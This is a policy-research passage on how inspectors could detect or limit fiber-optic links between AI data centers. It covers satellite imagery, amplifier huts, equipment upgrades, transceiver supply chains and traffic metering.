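Even a clear image of a crew laying fiber would not show what they were installing, because water pipes, gas lines and power cables go in similar trenches, and several of them come on similar reels. Someone would have to visit the trench or check the permit to find out.

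### Tests on pipelines, excavators and drains

No published study appears to have measured how often imagery detects fiber installation. The closest operational experience comes from companies that monitor pipelines for nearby digging. GIM International's *Pipeline Integrity Management from Space* (2016) describes a radar trial along a 238 km pipeline route. The trial compared six images, taken 22 to 66 days apart over eight months, with helicopter reports and a list of planned excavations within 50 m of the route. At those intervals, a fiber crew that worked at one spot for a day would have left well before the next image, so only lasting changes to the ground would reveal the work.

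LiveEO, which sells satellite monitoring, claims that its service gave a Spanish oil pipeline operator early detection of 73% of the serious intrusions the operator had previously overlooked. That figure is for intrusions on a pipeline and is not a detection rate for fiber.

Monitoring a pipeline is also easier than finding new fiber. The company knows where its pipe is and wants to detect any digging nearby, whereas an inspector would have to search a much wider area and tell fiber installation apart from other digging. False alarms are a problem even for pipelines, because most activity along the route is harmless. NETL gives mowing, walking and motorcycle traffic as examples. It also notes that a backhoe can arrive, dig and damage a pipe in under 30 minutes, far less than any satellite's revisit time.

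Software can find excavators in satellite images fairly reliably. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), a program detected them with 81% precision, so about one detection in five was wrong. Many of the errors were road graders, which look similar from above. Precision rose to 91% after the researchers also trained the program to recognize graders. But a country has huge numbers of excavators, and even a perfect detector would mostly find house and road construction.

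Automated searches for construction can also miss fiber if they filter out small or brief changes. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for a US intelligence research program. It searches large regions at 10 m resolution and then examines promising places at 2 m. For the first search, the system combines each sensor's images from a whole year into one median image and discards any detection smaller than 7,200 square meters. Bare soil that grass covers again within two months would mostly vanish from the yearly image. These choices are sensible for finding large building sites. Another system could keep small, brief changes, but it would also produce many more false alarms.

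The closest measured results for detecting fiber that is already buried are for farm drainage pipes. Aarhus University reports success rates for drone cameras of 48% with visible light, 59% with several wavelength bands and 69% with thermal infrared. These are probably shares of fields, because they match 14, 17 and 20 of the 29 fields in *Overall results and key findings on the use of UAV visible-color, multispectral* (2020). That study describes visible-light images as detecting "at least some drain lines," so visible-light cameras may have found much less than 48% of the pipe.

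Researchers have also trained a neural network to trace drains in Google Earth images. In *Detecting subsurface drainage pipes using a fully convolutional network with optical images*, its average Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap, was 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. Results for fiber should be considerably worse once the vegetation has recovered, because drains change the color and temperature of the soil above them by drying it, and fiber conduits do not.

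### Data centers are much easier

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two large sites. The first, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, has a planned footprint of 100,000 square meters, or about 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels. A free image from October 14, 2024, the day before the developer Khazna announced the project, showed the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground. At 10 m per pixel, the line could as easily have been a pipeline as a road, but a sharper image a month later showed it was the start of a paved road.

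Imagery also conflicted with Khazna's account. In April 2025, the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be nearing completion only around August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures."

At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although only 15 were permitted, according to the study. A satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation also estimated from a substation's size that it could supply about 150 MW, which matched the local utility's plans. Estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

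Both studies started with a known address. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because their buildings can look like warehouses. Epoch AI has had more success at scale, but it usually starts with other information too. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, including some in Madison County. Researchers then scanned the county for cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits helped them estimate the power capacity of such sites, often from the number of backup generators.

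The project began with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put the project's coverage in November 2025 at 15% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that by September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%. The estimate is very uncertain, since a later figure of 46% had a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Even so, a research group without inspection powers had probably located a large share of the world's AI chips.

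None of this settles which sites have fiber between them. Epoch AI notes that even neighboring buildings it counts as one data center "may or may not be networked together."

### A whole country or one corridor?

The best argument for searching a whole country is the discovery of China's missile silos. In 2021, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a Chinese state television video to locate a training area where inflatable domes covered new silos. Within a month, according to Korda, researchers looking for similar domes had found three more fields with room for 320 silos. Fiber trenches would be harder to spot because they look like thousands of other trenches, while the domes were large, unusual and grouped together in the desert.

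Cost is another reason to narrow the search. Prices for commercial imagery start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and can reach several hundred dollars. Even at the lowest price, photographing the 8 million square kilometers of the contiguous United States once would cost about $120 million.

An inspector would need images of more than the straight line between sites A and B, because the cable could take a detour. Every route up to 20% longer than the direct 64 km lies inside an ellipse of about 2,600 square kilometers. One set of images of that area would cost about $38,000, and the eight sets in the earlier example would cost about $310,000. For sites 300 km apart, the ellipse would be about 56,000 square kilometers, and each set would cost about $840,000. Permits and known rights of way could reduce the area considerably.

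Watching only the area around each site costs even less, and a new buried cable that runs all the way between the sites has to leave both of them. The area within 5 km of a site is 79 square kilometers, so weekly images of 100 declared sites would cost about $6 million a year at the lowest price. Much of the digging in those images would be for power and water, and a crew might lay a short spur to existing conduit in only a few days, so an inspector would want images more than once a week while a site was under suspicion.

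Imagery is therefore much better for checking a corridor between two known sites than for searching a country. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images in a similar way, to check states' nuclear declarations and plan inspections. An inspector of AI sites could compare each new trench near a declared site with permits and requests to mark buried utilities. A trench with no matching record would be a strong reason to visit, but an evader could avoid the mismatch by having a carrier obtain the permits.

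## Do amplifier huts give away long routes?

Amplifier huts are good evidence that a long fiber route exists. A long cable needs one of these powered buildings about every 80 km, and they stay above ground for as long as the cable is in use, whereas grass can hide the buried cable within a season. The huts are much weaker evidence of who is using the route, and two sites less than about 100 km apart may not need any.

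### Why the light needs strengthening

Engineers measure how much light a fiber absorbs or scatters in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB means a factor of ten:

loss in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power in ÷ power out)

Ordinary long-distance fiber loses about 0.2 dB per km, so an 80 km span loses 16 dB and about 2.5% of the light arrives. After another 80 km, 2.5% of that remains, or about 0.06% of the original light.

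| Distance | Loss | Light that arrives without amplifiers | Huts at 80 km spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 km (sites A and B) | 12.8 dB | 5% | 0 |
| 80 km | 16 dB | 2.5% | 0 |
| 150 km | 30 dB | 0.1% | 1 |
| 300 km | 60 dB | One millionth | 3 |
| 1,100 km | 220 dB | Effectively none | 13 |

At 1,100 km, a wavelength that started out at one milliwatt would deliver about one photon every two weeks.

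Real cables do slightly worse because every splice and connector adds some loss. Michael Thomas, whose company Network Connex builds huts, says builders usually place one before the loss exceeds 23 dB, a loss that leaves 0.5% of the light. Thomas (2025), *7 Reasons the AI Era Depends on ILA Huts*, gives a typical spacing of 50 to 80 miles (80 to 129 km). At 0.2 dB per km, a cable reaches 23 dB after 115 km, so a spacing of 129 km would need fiber with lower loss than usual.

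### Amplifiers and regenerators

Most huts contain amplifiers. In the usual design, a laser pumps energy into erbium atoms in a short piece of special fiber. When the weakened signal passes through, the atoms release more light of the same wavelength, in step with the signal. This strengthens dozens of wavelengths at once without reading any of the data.

Each amplifier also adds some noise and strengthens the noise from earlier ones. On a long enough route, the noise makes the signal unreadable, so the operator needs a regenerator, which turns the light into an electrical signal, recovers the data and sends it out again as light. Every wavelength needs a transceiver facing each way, so regenerating 64 wavelengths on one fiber pair takes 128 transceivers. An inspector could get a good estimate of the link's capacity by counting them.

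Unfortunately for inspectors, long cables need fewer regenerators than they used to. The Bureau of Land Management's *Environmental Assessment, Decision Record, and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1999) describes a planned 611-mile cable from Denver to Salt Lake City with nine amplifier sites and two regeneration stations. Modern transceivers can send data over thousands of kilometers using amplifiers alone, so a new cable of that length would probably need no regenerators.

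The Denver cable also roughly fits the 80 km rule. Its 11 sites divide 983 km into 12 spans averaging 82 km. The federal file listed the number of sites, even though all but one were to be on private land.

By the same rule, a 1,100 km route, roughly the distance between Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, needs 13 huts. Epoch AI's 4,800 km network needs about 60 amplifier sites, some of which could be inside the 23 data centers. If the data centers were evenly spaced, the network would need only two huts between each neighboring pair, or 46 in total.

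### What stands in the field

Meta's *ILA Evo* (2025) describes the traditional in-line amplifier (ILA) hut as a concrete or wood-framed shell on a concrete foundation, with wall-mounted air conditioners, lead-acid batteries, a diesel generator and a chain-link fence. A factory assembles and fits out the building, a special truck carries it to the site, and a heavy crane lifts it into place, so the site needs a road or track that can take both vehicles. It also needs a grid connection.

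The first huts could be as small as 10 by 10 feet, according to Thomas. Some are now 24 by 36 feet, with several on one site. A building that size would cover about 320 pixels in a satellite image with 50 cm pixels, so it is easy to see but harder to recognize as an amplifier hut. It looks like the equipment shelter beside a cell tower, and other utilities also put small fenced buildings in fields.

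The electricity supply may be more distinctive. Meta says a rack of equipment used to draw 600 to 800 watts and now draws 2 to 4 kW. North American huts typically use 2.5 to 3 times as much power as their equipment does, mostly because of inefficient cooling. A hut with 24 racks of 2 kW each would draw 120 to 144 kW, about as much as 100 American homes. The local utility would know the hut's address and the name on its account.

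Power lines can create public records too. In *BLM issues Decision for Fiber Optic Line*, the Bureau of Land Management approved changes to Vero's route from Reno to Las Vegas, including new power and fiber connections to huts at Bonnie Claire and Amargosa. It also approved new huts in Hawthorne and Tonopah and a fiber connection to a hut on private land at Gabbs. An inspector could trace much of the route from those five place names alone.

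Other huts leave less of a record. EXA Infrastructure, which runs more than 300 amplifier sites in Europe, uses modular steel cabins and can make them blend in with their surroundings. The cabins usually don't need complex building permits, according to the company's *Behind the Scenes of Europe’s Digital Infrastructure* (2025). EXA also plans to run more of its sites on solar power.

Meta wants to make construction quicker and less conspicuous, although its stated reasons are speed, cost and efficiency. Its proposed building arrives as flat panels that two people can lift, needs little or no concrete, and takes three or four days to install. Meta had not chosen a cooling system when it published the design, and the more efficient options might still require a crane. If the design works, an inspector relying on weekly images could miss the construction entirely, but the finished building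 would still be there to find.

### A hundred fiber pairs in one rack

Until recently, a large link would have needed a conspicuous amount of amplifier equipment. Xenos (2026), in *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks*, gives the conventional density as four fiber pairs per rack and 16 per hut. Xenos works for Ciena, which makes the equipment, but Thomas's estimate that 144 pairs (288 strands) might need 36 racks also works out to four pairs per rack.

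At that density, the 120 pairs in the large link described earlier would fill 30 racks at every amplifier site. Each site would need eight huts of the kind Xenos describes, for a total of 104 along a 1,100 km route. Newer huts can be much bigger. In the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7* (2026), Thomas says huts may have from 17 to 200 racks. A row of huts, or one unusually big hut, would suggest somebody planned to light a lot of fiber.

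Amplifier huts are becoming a less useful clue to long routes. Ciena's new amplifiers serve 128 fiber pairs from a single rack, so the large link would need only one rack per site. Nokia's *When AI meets line systems* claims 160 pairs per rack, with over 60% less power per pair, and Cisco claims a 75% power saving. Xenos gives the example of a 20 Pbit/s network that would need 22 conventional huts but could use just one of a newer kind.

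Ciena is making versions of the new equipment for both older and newer huts, according to Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center fiber networks*. At 2 to 4 kW each, 30 conventional racks draw 60 to 120 kW. A replacement that uses 75% less power would still draw 15 to 30 kW in a single rack, which an old hut may be unable to supply or cool. The owner might then have to ask the utility for a bigger connection.

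Manufacturers claim all of these savings for new products. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm, reported in September that Ciena had announced its first order for this type of amplifier from a very large cloud company, and that Nokia had won a place in another such company's network design. Most existing huts presumably still have the older equipment.

The small number of manufacturers could help inspectors. An analyst quoted by Fierce Network estimates that Ciena, Cisco and Nokia account for 90% of optical transport sales to cloud providers. Cignal AI says components for amplifier systems take 12 to 18 months to arrive, if a buyer can get them at all. An agreement could require manufacturers to report where they deliver large orders. A buyer who needed amplifiers for only one or two fiber pairs could avoid this reporting by using old or secondhand ones.

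### What a hut proves

A hut is strong evidence of a long-distance route, and it helps an inspector find the rest of the route. The next hut in either direction should be about 80 to 100 km away, probably beside the same road or railway.

But a hut seldom has only one user. Thomas describes huts as colocation facilities, where several companies can rent space for their own equipment. An operator that leases strands in an existing cable can put its amplifiers in the huts that already serve that cable, and the huts would look the same from outside. As with leased fiber, the hut owner's records might name only a carrier.

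A small user's amplifiers need very little room. Juniper Networks' *Optical Inline Amplifier* describes a unit less than two inches high that handles 96 wavelengths in both directions, typically draws 75 watts, and can run on household voltage. A single fiber pair over 300 km would need three of these boxes, using 225 watts in total. They would fit in the back room of any building near the cable, so the operator wouldn't need a hut. A medium link uses a wider spectrum and might need a second box at each site, which would be no harder to hide.

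An inspector allowed inside the hut could also estimate the number of lit fiber pairs by counting the amplifiers in use, because each lit pair needs its own amplification. The inspector could not work out the number of wavelengths from this count, because the same amplifier can carry 1 or 96.

The amplifier's output power may indicate how many wavelengths a link is using. By Juniper's figures, it is about 1 milliwatt for one wavelength and 95 milliwatts for a full set. However, operators often fill unused channels with noise to keep the total power steady, so a reading of 95 milliwatts would not prove that the link was carrying data at full capacity.

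### How far a link can go without a hut

Many of the most plausible links between AI sites are too short to need an amplifier hut, which is the greatest weakness of huts as evidence. The equipment at each end can include amplifiers, and a link needs no hut if they can make up for its loss in a single span. *SDN Inline Amplifier*, from the Czech research network CESNET, describes a model that handles up to 25 dB, the loss over 125 km of fiber at 0.2 dB per km. Juniper's amplifier has a standard range of up to 30 dB, or 150 km. It can reach 35 dB, or 175 km, but then it no longer strengthens all colors of light equally.

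These distances assume no loss at splices, and the signal gets noisier as the span gets longer, so the operator may have to accept a lower data rate. For longer spans, Nokia offers Raman amplification, in which a laser at the end of the link turns the cable's fiber into an amplifier. For tens of terabits per second over ordinary fiber, a reasonable guess at the practical limit on span length is about 150 km. On a 300 km route, spans that long would reduce the number of huts from three to one.

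WhiteFiber's 83 km link, with a loss of about 17 dB, is well within this limit. Neither StorageReview nor the network supplier's account, Haim's *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment*, mentions amplifiers along the way. The link could have worked without them, but the lack of any mention doesn't prove that it did.

Almost any link in the 10 to 100 km range that Corning's researchers considered best for training could also do without a hut.

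### Hollow-core fiber

Hollow-core fiber, a newer kind of fiber, could remove many of the huts on longer routes. It guides light through air instead of solid glass, so the light travels about 1.5 times as fast and can lose less power. Researchers at the University of Southampton, working with Microsoft, reported the lowest loss yet in an optical fiber, according to *Southampton achieves ‘record’ low signal loss with hollow fiber* (2025). TechRadar's *A potential revolution* puts the loss at 0.091 dB per km, less than half that of ordinary fiber.

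At that rate, light could travel 176 km before losing 16 dB, and a 1,100 km route would need six huts instead of 13. Francesco Poletti, who co-invented the design, told reporters that operators could skip "one in every two or three amplifier sites" (Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed research team builds hollow-core cable with lowest signal loss recorded*), which would leave about seven to nine huts.

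Laboratory tests have used shorter spans than the record-low loss would allow. Hong, Ali and colleagues sent data repeatedly around a loop of about 360 km, with amplifiers roughly every 120 km (*Real-Time, Fully-Loaded C-band, Low-Latency, Long-Haul Transmission over Hollow-Core Fiber*, 2025). They achieved 25.6 Tbit/s over 1,439 km and 20.6 Tbit/s over twice that distance. The light entered each span at about 2.8 watts, around 30 times the full output of Juniper's amplifier.

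A Chinese field trial went much further without a hut. In June 2026, the fiber manufacturer YOFC announced that it had sent 51.3 Tbit/s over 206.5 km of hollow-core fiber with no amplifier along the way (Tom's Hardware, *China's hollow-core fiber trial pushes 51.3 Tb/s over 128 miles*). YOFC ran the test with China Telecom on a commercial cable, according to TechSpot. That is nearly the capacity of the medium link described earlier, at a distance where ordinary fiber would normally need two huts. The result is the companies' own claim.

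Hollow-core fiber is still rare. In late 2024, Microsoft announced plans to install 15,000 km of it within two years. After the Southampton result, Tom's Hardware reported that about 1,200 km of Microsoft's hollow-core fiber was carrying live traffic. If these figures are in fiber kilometers, 1,200 km is only enough for two fiber pairs on a 300 km route.

An evader could not get this advantage by leasing existing ordinary fiber. Unless a carrier already had hollow-core strands on the right route, the evader would have to install a new cable, which would add construction even though there would be fewer huts to hide.

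## Can an existing route be upgraded unseen?

An operator with a declared link may be able to break a capacity limit by installing better equipment at the ends of its existing fiber, without a new cable, permit or amplifier hut. If the route is too short to need huts, all the work happens inside the two data centers. With equipment on sale in 2026, a 1.6 Tbit/s link can grow to more than 50 Tbit/s on the same two strands, and to thousands of Tbit/s if the cable's other strands are unused.

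### Where a cable's capacity comes from

A strand of glass has no data rate of its own. It guides whatever light enters it, so a cable's capacity depends mainly on what the operator attaches to the ends:

capacity = fiber pairs × (usable spectrum ÷ spacing between wavelengths) × data rate per wavelength

The glass does impose a ceiling, because it weakens the light and distorts it at high power. Most links run well below that ceiling.

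Operators usually start with the C band, a range of infrared light that ordinary amplifiers strengthen well. OIF's *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024), an industry standard for 800 Gbit/s transceivers, divides this band into 32 channels spaced 150 GHz apart. A full C band therefore carries 32 × 800 Gbit/s, or 25.6 Tbit/s, on one fiber pair.

### Five ways to add capacity

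Adding wavelengths takes the least work. An operator using four of the 32 channels can increase its capacity eightfold by plugging in 28 more transceivers at each end.

Faster transceivers often add less capacity than their speed suggests. OIF's 400 Gbit/s standard supports 75 GHz spacing, so 64 channels fit in the C band and carry 25.6 Tbit/s, the same as a band full of 800 Gbit/s channels. Replacing 400 Gbit/s transceivers with 800 Gbit/s ones doubles the capacity of a link that uses a few channels but adds nothing to a full one. Upgrading older equipment adds more. For example, a fiber pair carrying 96 wavelengths of 100 Gbit/s would go from 9.6 to 25.6 Tbit/s.

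Distance is no longer much of an obstacle to the higher speed. Juniper gives a nominal range of 450 km at 800 Gbit/s, 900 km at 600 Gbit/s and 1,800 km at 400 Gbit/s. According to an article in Optical Connections (2026), 800 Gbit/s can reach up to 1,700 km.

Also using the L band, a neighboring range of slightly longer wavelengths, roughly doubles the capacity again. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes using both bands to put 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s, or 51.2 Tbit/s, on each fiber pair. L-band light needs its own amplifiers, but on routes shorter than about 150 km, Meta needs none between the sites.

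On longer routes, technicians would have to visit every hut, but they might not need to enlarge the huts. According to Cignal AI's *New Capabilities and Solutions for DCI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a webinar, Cisco says an older hut with a 3 kW power budget can support four or five amplifiers covering both bands. Cisco's newer design fits 16 into the same budget, so such a hut could serve three or four times as many fiber pairs without a bigger grid connection.

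Researchers have also tried a third range, the S band. *Record 202.3 Tb/s Transmission over Field-Deployed Fibre* (Yang, Sillekens and colleagues, 2024) reports an estimated capacity of 202.3 Tbit/s over installed city fiber, and 189.5 Tbit/s achieved after decoding the signal. *On the Feasibility of SCL-Band Transmission* (Yang, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reports 100.8 Tbit/s over 1,552 km of low-loss fiber. These were experiments, and an operator could not simply order the equipment today. But an agreement that assumed a permanent maximum of about 50 Tbit/s per pair could prove wrong by a factor of four.

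Lighting spare strands increases capacity in proportion to the number of pairs lit. A 432-strand cable has 216 pairs, which together could carry 11 Pbit/s at Meta's rate per pair. An operator that owns the cable can light the spare strands alone. An operator that leases only one pair would have to lease more, which would create a new record at the fiber's owner and perhaps require a splicing crew.

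Pulling a new cable through spare conduit can add even more capacity, but it is the only one of these upgrades that always requires outdoor work. An 864-strand cable could add 22 Pbit/s, and some cables of that size are thin enough for a 1.25-inch conduit like those Zayo planned in Oregon. A crew opens the access vaults and pulls or blows the cable from one to the next. At Zayo's spacing, a 64 km route would have 60 to 84 vaults. The crew would have vans and open vaults along the route for some days or weeks, but would not dig a trench that a satellite could photograph.

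The cable might be the harder part to get in 2026. The head of Clearfield, a fiber equipment maker, said ribbon cables with more than 432 strands were "tough to get," according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*.

### A link that grows 3,840 times

Suppose sites A and B, 64 km apart, have a declared link of four 400 Gbit/s wavelengths. The operator owns the 432-strand cable, and all the strands already run into both buildings.

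| Step | Fiber pairs | Wavelengths per pair | Total capacity | Transceivers at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared link | 1 | 4 | 1.6 Tbit/s | 4 |
| Change to 800 Gbit/s transceivers | 1 | 4 | 3.2 Tbit/s | 4 |
| Fill the C band | 1 | 32 | 25.6 Tbit/s | 32 |
| Fill the L band | 1 | 64 | 51.2 Tbit/s | 64 |
| Light 11 more pairs | 12 | 64 | 614 Tbit/s | 768 |
| Light another 108 pairs | 120 | 64 | 6,144 Tbit/s | 7,680 |

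Sending a full gradient for a 2-trillion-parameter model would take 20 seconds over the declared link, but about 50 milliseconds over 12 full fiber pairs.

The equipment for 12 pairs would be easy to overlook in a large data center. Meta says it can now connect four fiber pairs per rack, so 12 pairs would take three racks at each site and 120 pairs would take 30. Each transceiver adds 10 to 15 watts to a router's power use, so even 7,680 of them would add at most 115 kW, not counting the routers and amplifiers. The smallest site in Epoch AI's scenario has about 196 kW for each rack of chips, so an inspector could not expect to detect the link from the site's electricity bill.

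Permits, satellite images and lease records would all look the same before and after the upgrade.

### How much fiber is unlit?

The best-known figures on dark fiber are more than 20 years old. Telecom companies laid far more cable in the late 1990s than they could sell, and estimates from the early 2000s often put the share of American long-distance fiber in use at only a few percent. Some estimates did not make clear whether they counted strands or compared traffic with the most the fiber could ever carry. Carriers have also had two decades to use up the excess, so these figures are not reliable evidence of how much fiber is dark today.

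No comparable national figure for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, nor does an estimate of spare conduit. Recent evidence is indirect, but it suggests that large blocks of spare strands are hard to find on the routes AI companies want. Meta says it needs so much fiber to connect its AI sites that "in most cases" it has to put new fiber in the ground. Verizon's dark fiber deal with Google, worth more than $1 billion, will use existing fiber where possible and new routes where necessary, according to IEEE ComSoc.

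An evader might need only one pair, which is much easier to find. New construction also routinely adds unlit strands, because extra fiber is cheap compared with digging. Epoch AI estimates that the 240 strands and their casing account for only about 11% of the cost of an installed cable.

An inspector can use the number of dark strands between two particular sites, which the cable's owner has in its inventory. A national average would be of little help.

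### Would 15,000 transceivers stand out?

Most upgrades need more transceivers, so an agreement could try to count them. At 800 Gbit/s per wavelength, a 6 Pbit/s link needs 7,500 transceivers at each end, or 15,000 in total.

These are coherent transceivers, a long-distance type that encodes data in several properties of the light instead of just its brightness. Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecast that manufacturers would ship more than 200,000 of the 800 Gbit/s pluggable kind in 2026. An order for 15,000 would be at most 7.5% of those shipments. Optical Connections projects more than 100,000, which would make the share at most 15%. At roughly $5,000 each, the price implied by Cignal AI's forecast, the order would cost about $75 million.

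A manufacturer would notice an order that big from an unfamiliar customer. In March 2026, Acacia, the Cisco subsidiary that leads this market, said it had shipped 25,000 ports of 800 Gbit/s so far (Acacia's *Expands Coherent Pluggable Portfolio with New Bright QSFP28 100ZR Module*). The order would have equaled 60% of that total.

An order for 15,000 coherent transceivers from a large cloud company would look ordinary. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 Pbit/s as an example of the capacity between a pair of its regions. If Meta used 800 Gbit/s coherent transceivers throughout, that would take 40,000 to 120,000 of them. A company buying on that scale could divert 15,000 to an undeclared link.

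As the market grows, each order will become less noticeable. IEEE ComSoc reported figures from the research firm Dell'Oro for the third quarter of 2026, which showed total shipments of coherent wavelengths up nearly 70% in a year. A headline in Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* describes 800 Gbit/s pluggables as "ramping toward millions of units." If shipments reached one million a year, an order of 15,000 would be 1.5% of the total.

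Smaller links already cannot be identified this way. Filling one fiber pair with 64 wavelengths takes 128 transceivers, which is less than 0.1% of the number Cignal AI forecasts for 2026.

An evader could also avoid the newest products by using 400 Gbit/s ports, which can fill a fiber just as well. Acacia says it has shipped 750,000 of them. A 6 Pbit/s link would need 30,000, or 4% of that total, and some could come from equipment that companies are replacing. An evader could also use the faster transceivers that manufacturers build into larger equipment. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) reports that six companies shipped nearly 100,000 of these at 1.2 Tbit/s or more in 2025. A count limited to 800 Gbit/s pluggables would miss both types.

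### What the makers know

Few companies make coherent transceivers in volume. At 800 Gbit/s, Cignal AI's webinar summary has Acacia well ahead, Ciena and Nokia increasing production quickly, and Marvell starting slowly. At 400 Gbit/s, Marvell and Acacia led shipments, according to Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026). These public summaries don't give each company's share of units shipped, so an inspector would need the companies' own sales records.

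Those records should at least identify the buyer in most cases. Standalone modules sold directly to network operators make up more than 80% of revenue from coherent pluggables, according to Cignal AI's *WDM Pluggable Optics Revenue to Reach $7.5 Billion by 2030* (2026). Cloud and colocation companies accounted for about $1.7 billion of the $2 billion spent in 2025.

There is no good public evidence that manufacturers know where a buyer installs each transceiver. The delivery address may be a warehouse, and the buyer can move transceivers between sites later. An agreement could require manufacturers to report serial numbers and operators to report where they use each one. Inspectors could then look for transceivers that a company bought but cannot account for.

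Equipment shortages make an upgrade harder to hide for now. Some suppliers of optical systems are quoting delivery dates in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc, partly because indium phosphide, the material used for the lasers, is scarce. A new buyer might wait more than a year for a large order, which would give inspectors time to ask about it. But a cloud company with equipment in stock or a long-term supply contract could start immediately.

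### Small modules and line systems

Pluggable transceivers are especially hard to track because they are small and fit standard slots. Cisco's 800 Gbit/s modules work in its own and other companies' routers and switches. They come in the same two shapes as many of the short-range transceivers used inside data centers, which are far more common. Manufacturers shipped almost 20 million short-range modules of 400 Gbit/s or faster in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). An inspector would have to read labels or query the equipment to tell the two kinds apart.

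The older design was easier to spot. Meta used to need separate boxes called transponders, each handling 4.8 to 6.4 Tbit/s and drawing up to 2 kW. Filling one fiber pair to 51.2 Tbit/s would have taken 8 to 11 of these boxes at each end. The same job now takes 64 modules in the front of a router.

Line systems, which combine and amplify wavelengths, are easier to track because they are bulkier and fewer companies make them. According to Dell'Oro, Ciena and Nokia account for more than 85% of sales of line systems bought separately from transceivers. Suppliers have also traditionally needed to know a route's length and loss to set up the equipment. That may change, because Cisco is developing systems that identify the type of fiber and adjust themselves without an optical expert on site.

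Tracking would also need the cooperation of China, where Huawei and ZTE are based. Both were among the five largest optical transport suppliers of 2025, along with Ciena, Nokia and Cisco, according to Fierce Network's *Dell’Oro*.

But even a complete register of line systems would not reveal the simplest upgrade, which is to add wavelengths to a system already declared. Some buyers now install equipment for both bands from the start, so the operator of sites A and B could declare a line system, use four wavelengths and later add the other 60 by buying only transceivers. The register would be more useful for limiting the number of lit fiber pairs, since each new pair needs its own amplification on all but the shortest routes.

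### Limiting strands, equipment or traffic

An agreement could cap the number of strands between two sites, the equipment attached to the strands, or the data they carry. In the table, each cap equals the declared link's current level.

| Upgrade | Breaks a limit on strands in use? | Breaks a limit on installed equipment? | Breaks a limit on measured traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wavelengths | No | Yes | Yes, when used |
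| Faster transceivers | No | Only if the limit is on total speed | Yes, when used |
| Another band | No | Yes | Yes, when used |
| Spare strands | Yes | Yes | Only if the meters cover them |
| New cable in spare conduit | Yes | Yes | Only if the meters cover it |

A limit on the number of strands is the simplest to check, because the number rarely changes and the cable's owner has records of it. Such a limit could rule out a 120-pair link between two sites, but it could not hold a link to 1.6 Tbit/s, because the two strands the operator declared can already carry 32 times as much.

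A limit on equipment comes closer to the capacity the operator can use. It should cover the transceivers' combined maximum speed, because a limit on their number would let the operator replace slow ones with fast ones. Using the maximum also covers adjustable modules like Juniper's, which an operator could declare at 400 Gbit/s and later run at 800 Gbit/s. But someone can plug in 60 extra modules after an inspection and remove them before the next one, so the limit would need frequent checks or seals on the unused slots.

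A limit on measured traffic is the only kind that is unaffected by upgrades to a declared fiber pair. If the operator may send an average of 1 Tbit/s, that limit applies whether the equipment can carry 2 Tbit/s or 50 Tbit/s. It also allows spare capacity, which operators have good reasons to install. The limit is hard to set, though, because training methods that exchange data less often could fit under a limit meant for backups and customer traffic.

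The meter's position also matters, because encryption could hide how much data a link carries. Meta encrypts its links between regions with MACsec, a standard that hides the contents of each packet but still lets a meter count packets and measure their sizes. OIF has started work on a common way to encrypt the whole optical signal, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OIF Launches 7 New Projects Targeting 448G Electrical Interfaces, 200G Bidirectional Optics*. With that kind of encryption, a meter on the outgoing fiber would probably register a constant stream of scrambled bits whether the link was busy or idle, so it would have to count the data before encryption, inside the operator's building.

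A traffic limit, like a network tap, works only if inspectors know about every fiber in use. A meter on the declared pair between sites A and B would not measure traffic on the cable's other 430 strands, so inspectors would have to confirm that each one was dark or put a meter on it too.

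## Are submarine links easier to find?

A new submarine cable between two countries is probably the hardest kind of link to hide. It takes a specialist ship, a contract with one of a few builders, and approval from the government at each end. An operator that leases fiber in an existing cable, or upgrades fiber it already holds, avoids most of this. In the United States, though, leasing or upgrading submarine fiber still leaves more of a record than doing the same on land.

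### Ships, surveys and beaches

A cable across an ocean needs a repeater, which is an amplifier in a pressure-proof housing, roughly every 60 to 100 km. Equipment on shore powers the repeaters through a conductor in the cable. Four companies, based in the United States, France, Japan and China, build most of these systems. Before construction, a survey ship maps the seabed with sonar to find a route around rocks, wrecks and other cables.

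The world has only about 60 cable ships, and many mostly do repairs. Large ships on international voyages have to broadcast their identity and position, and a ship laying cable moves slowly along a planned line for weeks. The captain could switch off the transmitter, but inspectors could notice that one of these few ships had stopped broadcasting and search for it with radar satellites.

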